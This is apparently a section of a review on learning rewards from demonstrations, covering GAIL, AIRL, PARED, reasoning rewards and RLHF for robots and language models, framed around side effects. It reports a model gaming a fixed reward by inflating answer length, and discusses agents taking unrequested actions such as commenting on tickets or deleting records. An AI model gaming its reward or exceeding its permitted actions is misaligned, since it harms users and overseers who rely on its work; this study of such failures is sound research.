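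Suppose a robot measures only steps and assumes that people dislike them. Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability that Alice chooses a 6-step detour over a 4-step route is at most a half, and equals a half only when $\beta$ is 0. After several detours, the robot settles on a $\beta$ near 0, which indicates that its model doesn't explain her choices. But if the robot also allows for the possibility that she *enjoys* walking, the detours fit a high $\beta$, and the robot has no sign that a feature is missing.

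Both outcomes occurred when 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The arm's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people were protecting | Result |
|---|---|
| The laptop, a known feature | 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right reward |
| Their own body, a missing feature | Low confidence in every reward |
| Their own body, from a different starting position | Some demonstrations also avoided the laptop, and the arm became confident that the laptop was the reason |

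The last result is a serious limitation for side effects, because the things people protect are often close together. In a fourth test, which used a known feature, people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the arm's definition of the task favoured lowering it at once. This made a single demonstration hard to interpret, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

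For physical corrections, the arm compares the person's push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the importance of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so it gives a high $\hat\beta$. Twisting the cup upright may lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so $\hat\beta$ is low. The arm then scales its usual weight update by the probability that the push was about a known feature.

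Another 12 people corrected an arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the arm lacked the relevant feature, it behaved significantly better if it scaled the update than if it learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. People's ratings of unintended learning differed significantly between the methods, but their ratings of how well the arm understood or completed the task did not.

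The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson from a push it can't explain, but the robot still doesn't learn the right one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could ignore such pushes, or stop and ask about them. Where side effects are concerned, low confidence is most useful as a reason to stop, and ignoring the push seems unwise. If Alice pushes the arm away from a vase that it has no feature for, an arm that ignores her will go back to its old path and hit the vase.

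### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also get better at things, so their early behaviour can misrepresent what they want. Suppose Alice breaks ten vases in her first ten trips across a new room, then takes the detour on the next ninety. A learner that assumes she never changes would average over all hundred trips and get a rate of one breakage in ten, which corresponds to a weight of about −4.2 in the earlier taxi-method calculation. The last ninety trips suggest that she minds breaking vases much more than that weight implies.

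*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's mistakes fade over time, it can do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest action is the best one, but it can't recover the reward itself.

The observer can do better if the person's estimates of the reward converge on the true values while their choices keep following the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and works backwards through the formula. If the person learns at a reasonable rate, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

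This guarantee has a gap for side effects because it applies only once the person has taken every available action at least once, and it weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer. If Alice breaks a vase on one trip in a thousand, the bound on the error is roughly a hundred times looser than if she broke one in ten. If she never breaks one, there is no bound. The paper leaves open whether an observer can always match such a person's behaviour efficiently under a different measure of error.

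### Plans longer than the recording

A skilled and patient person can be just as misleading. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the more accurate model would then select the wrong reward, and that model would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring task even if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

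A model that includes the person's plan might also predict details of their work that a model without it misses. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but doubt that it would always be enough to make the first model the better predictor. They note that language models which treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted text better than models built around grammar. The available data make the problem worse, because online services tend to hold either short records of many people or long records of one person's online activity, with little about the rest of their life.

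Suppose Alice waters a pot of bare soil every day for a flower that will come up on day 100. A robot that has watched her for two months may infer that she likes watering, and see no harm in replacing the soil. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as whether she would still water the pot if she knew the seed was dead, but the robot can test that prediction only if it has considered that there might be a seed.

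## Language models: rewards learned from written demonstrations by adversarial training

If a robot can't learn about vases because nobody gave it a feature for them, one remedy is to stop listing features by hand. Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and use the classifier's score as the agent's reward. If the agent breaks vases and the demonstrator doesn't, the classifier learns to associate broken vases with the agent, so breaking one lowers the reward. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and later on language models, whose behaviour is mostly text.

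### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They started from maximum causal entropy IRL, which has to solve a reinforcement learning problem every time it adjusts the reward. They proved that if nothing restricts the reward, learning it and then training a policy on it produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does. An agent can therefore learn to match these frequencies directly.

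With only a few demonstrations, an exact match would rule out every action that happens not to appear in them. GAIL uses a classifier to measure the mismatch more smoothly. Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability, according to the classifier, that an action came from the demonstrator. Then GAIL solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

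where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy and $\lambda$ its importance. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it separates these recordings from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy slightly so that the classifier takes more of its actions for the demonstrator's.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as demonstrators. On most of the harder tasks, it reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator on the humanoid task, where copying actions never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's methods did worse than acting at random on a four-legged "ant". But GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as training an agent on the true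 reward does.

The classifier is useful only during training. For any given agent, the best classifier is $D=p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how often the demonstrator and the agent choose a given behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator takes the detour round the vase on 95% of trips, and the agent starts by choosing at random. The table shows each route's score, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is positive for behaviour more typical of the demonstrator than of the agent.

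| Route | Person | Agent at first | Score at first | Agent after training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 5% | 50% | −2.3 | 5% | 0 |
| Detour | 95% | 50% | +0.6 | 95% | 0 |

When training succeeds, the classifier gives every input a probability of one half. The agent has learned to go round the vase, but a new agent trained on the final classifier would get the same reward whether or not it went round.

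### A reward that survives a change of maze

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a reward remains at the end. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives it the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The algorithm already knows $\pi(a\mid s)$, the agent's probability of taking the action, so it only has to learn $f$. Successful training still brings $D$ to one half, but now does so when $f$ equals the log of the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. In the vase example, $f$ is −3.0 for the short way and −0.05 for the detour. The difference of 2.9 is close to the 3 points by which the detour is better for someone who weights a broken vase at −5.

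However, $f$ still scores actions by how good they were in the training environment. If somebody moves the furniture, "turn left here" keeps its high score even when the left side is blocked. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $h$ absorbs the terms that change a reward without changing behaviour, like the $\Phi$ terms that caused trouble when the discount factor was wrong. The function $g$ can depend only on the current state, and it is the part to keep as the learned reward. It provably equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state, the outcome of every action is certain and the states are sufficiently connected.

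They tested this by changing the environment after learning the reward. In a small maze, the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a new agent to the goal. In a second test, they shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. An agent retrained on AIRL's state-only reward turned round and crawled forward on its hind legs, scoring 130. The policy GAIL had learned for the original ant scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316.

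Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance. On an unchanged half-cheetah, Fu and colleagues scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could also depend on actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later examined which training algorithms and environments allow a transferable reward to be recovered. A state-only reward can still penalise breaking a vase, because "the vase is broken" describes a state.

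### Eight properties of a written answer

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as an MDP with no reward function. The state is the text so far, an action adds a *token* (a word or part of one), and the next state is the longer text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, which removes one source of error in IRL. This is true only while the model is writing, because the consequences of sending an email or editing a file depend on the world outside the text.

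Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied the adversarial approach to whole answers. Their method is called PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It returns to a short list of features so that people can inspect the reward. Eight numbers describe each answer:

- scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, which another language model assigns
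- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model finds in the text
- the length in tokens

A logistic classifier then estimates the probability that an answer with features $z$ is a demonstration:

$$D(z)=\sigma\big(w\cdot P_2(z)+b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $P_2(z)$ lists the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair. There are therefore 44 weights and a constant $b$, few enough for a person to read. The reward is $\log D(z)$.

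The demonstrations were answers for adults and for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. Wiliński and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, they left the model unchanged, generated 16 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred these picks to random ones in 58.2% of the comparisons it decided. The result was clearer for children (62.7%) than for adults (54.1%, with a margin of error that includes 50%). The classifiers could tell demonstrations from the model's answers fairly well, but choosing among 16 similar answers from one model is harder.

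The second use is to train the model on the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to the original, excluding ties. *Fine-tuning* means training the model to reproduce the 4,000 demonstrations. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, here using the demonstration as the better answer and the model's own as the worse.

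| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED without fine-tuning | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on fine-tuning for both audiences, although its margin of error overlaps with DPO's. Maximising the two scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse (third row), which suggests that the demonstrations added something. But this pattern did not hold for another model, Gemma 3-4B, where the direct method reached 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED after fine-tuning.

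Despite the paper's title, people were involved only indirectly. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, Gemma scored the features and Gemini judged the results. The recovered reward therefore describes how GPT-5.1 answers when told to write for a child. Those answers reflect whatever its developers taught it about people's preferences. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the judge may favour a certain style or length.

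### Longer answers for a higher score

The short list of features made it possible to find a flaw in the reward. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifiers once and kept them fixed while training the fine-tuned model. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532, because the weights favoured longer answers. For adults, length (in units of 2,048 tokens) had a weight of +2.57 and its square +2.75. Leaving aside interactions with other features, that growth would multiply the odds of an answer passing for a demonstration by about ten.

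By the end, the classifier rated a randomly chosen answer from the model as more typical of the demonstrator than a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time.

Refitting the classifiers during training largely removed the shortcut. Once the model's answers became longer than the demonstrations, length stopped being a sign of a demonstration, and refitting could change the weight the classifiers gave it. Answers then averaged about 648 tokens. The win rate was 85.8% with refitting and 58.1% without it.

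Leaving out length, a badly chosen feature, avoided most of the damage that refitting repaired. With the other seven features, the fine-tuned model won 83.7% of comparisons without refitting and 84.6% with it. The model that was not fine-tuned also won 84.6%, compared with 72.1% when length was included.

In theory, the agent improves under these methods by matching the demonstrator's features. When Qwen started without fine-tuning, a measure of the distance between the two sets of features fell by 69%, as expected. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the distance increased, even though this starting point gave the best win rate. So something other than closer imitation seems to account for part of the gain.

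### Rewards for steps and rewards in code

A classifier may also learn to recognise a writer's style instead of good work. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this in R-AIRL, a method for step-by-step reasoning. Its good examples include the model's own reasoning when it reaches the same answer as the demonstration, and its bad examples include demonstrations with planted errors, so style alone no longer separates the two groups.

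On school mathematics problems with human demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.1% correctly after fine-tuning and 85.8% after training with R-AIRL. The 85.8% came from giving the reward only at the end of the reasoning. Rewarding every token made training unstable and reduced the score to 38.4%. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, when counting whichever reward spacing worked best for each. Using the reward to choose among 16 attempts helped in 26 of 27 settings.

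The reward also helped locate mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in correct reasoning, the sharpest drop in reward came within one token of the error up to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. A similar signal could show which step of an agent's work did damage. But the training examples would need to change, because under R-AIRL a run that broke the vase and still finished the task would count as a good example.

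*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. The language model reads demonstrations, along with random behaviour as negative examples, and proposes several reward functions. The system scores each one with AIRL's classification objective, keeps the best, and has the language model revise them using examples they misclassified. The system can also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples.

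In grid mazes, eight demonstrations per task were enough to learn rewards that often worked as well as the true one. On a task that required opening two doors, agents trained on the program succeeded every time, while GAIL succeeded 37% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations. But the comparison was uneven, because GAIL's classifier received pictures of the maze, while the program received an exact list of what was in each cell. On a harder task with matching doors, agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward.

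A readable reward can help with side effects, since a designer can check whether it mentions vases and add a line if it doesn't. But Sapora and colleagues prepared their data in a way that would discard much of the evidence about side effects. In the mazes, only the last state of each demonstration counted as good behaviour, so the program never learned from the route. If a person had walked round a vase, the last state would show an intact vase but not the detour. For tasks in a phone's clock app, the bad examples came from people using other apps. None showed someone setting a timer correctly but deleting an alarm on the way, so the data gave no basis for penalising the deletion.

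### Reading a reward back out of a model

IRL can also be used to infer what reward would explain the answers of a language model that has already been trained. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward to train the models to write less toxic text. They then applied a maximum margin method to pairs of answers, each pairing a non-toxic answer from the trained model with a toxic one from the original.

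The recovered rewards classified about 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. Training a fresh copy of the smaller model on its recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same reduction as training on the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

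This could help auditors check what a developer's training has encouraged. However, very different rewards fitted equally well. Eight versions from a single training run all classified accurately, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a weakness for an audit, because the auditor wants to know which reward the model follows. The test also paired toxic answers with non-toxic ones, which specified in advance what the method should look for. An auditor looking for an unknown side effect wouldn't know which pairs to collect.

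Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose separating the reward from the agent altogether. A model would learn from expert data alone to score how well a state fits that data, and a second function would turn the score into a reward. Automated attackers would then search the reward for flaws, which human experts would correct. Developers could then reuse the same reward for many agents. The paper was published in a track for speculative ideas and illustrates the proposal only with a toy example.

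In PARED's experiments, the model exploited length when the classifiers stayed fixed, and refitting them against the model's new answers corrected this. If a reward were learned without any agent, its auditors would have to find such shortcuts. But the fixed classifiers did well once length was removed, so a reusable reward may be feasible if its features are good. A score for resemblance to expert data would also have the same problem as in Lavaland, where the robot avoided gold as well as lava because both were unfamiliar.

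### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the better-known way to learn a reward for a language model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and a reward model learns to predict their choices using the Boltzmann formula for two options. RLHF and IRL both infer a reward from what people choose and then train a policy on it. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish them by the data they use, which is behaviour for IRL and preferences for RLHF.

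A careful demonstrator never shows the agent harmful behaviour such as breaking a vase, but in RLHF a person comparing two of the agent's own runs may see it and reject that run. The adversarial methods also get their bad examples from the agent, but no person judges those examples. The classifier penalises any difference from the demonstrations, whether it is a broken vase or an unusual turn of phrase. In RLHF a person decides which differences matter, but can only judge those they notice.

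Sun and van der Schaar describe RLHF as the proven approach for conversational systems, where qualities such as helpfulness are hard to measure directly. They add that OpenAI gets continuous feedback from its very large user base. Fanconi and colleagues note that, for reasoning, developers often use programs that check the answer. Demonstrations still play a large part, mainly in fine-tuning, which copies them without learning a reward.

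### An unrequested comment on a ticket

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gave the example of an office agent that replies to a customer about an outage, as asked, but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Recordings of people doing the same job would contain some evidence against the comment. Suppose people comment after 2% of such requests and the agent comments after 15%. The best GAIL classifier would give the comment a score of $\log(0.02/0.15)$, or about −2, and training would push the agent's rate down towards 2%.

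This works only if the recordings include the relevant actions. PARED's eight features describe only a written answer, so a polite and helpful reply would score the same whether or not the agent had also changed the ticket. A reward for office work would need features for what the agent edited and whom it notified.

The recordings also wouldn't show why people ignored the ticket. They may not have been allowed to comment, or they may have had nothing to add. If they had nothing to add, the agent should be free to comment when it has something useful to say. A small set of recordings can make a permitted action look forbidden, as with the route behind the sofa.

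Rare and serious harms are harder still. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 runs and people never do. This difference would add only 0.00007 to GAIL's measure of mismatch, which runs from 0 to about 1.39. An equally rare spelling mistake would add the same amount, because the classifier compares how often things happen and has no information about how bad they are. More demonstrations from careful people wouldn't change that. Somebody would have to tell the agent that deleting records is worse, by comparing two runs or by writing a rule.

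None of these language-model studies measured the side effects of an agent acting in the world. Sapora and colleagues trained agents that moved through mazes and operated a phone, but measured only whether the agents completed the task. The closest evidence comes from Papadopoulos and Vouros's simulated robots, which also learned using a classifier but did far more damage than the people who demonstrated the tasks.

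The office benchmark would make a good test, since it already records which changes each task allows. Researchers could collect demonstrations from office workers, learn a reward from them with features for edits and notifications, train an agent on that reward, and count its unauthorised changes on new tasks. Comparing it with an agent fine-tuned on the same demonstrations would show whether learning a reward prevents more unauthorised changes than fine-tuning does.
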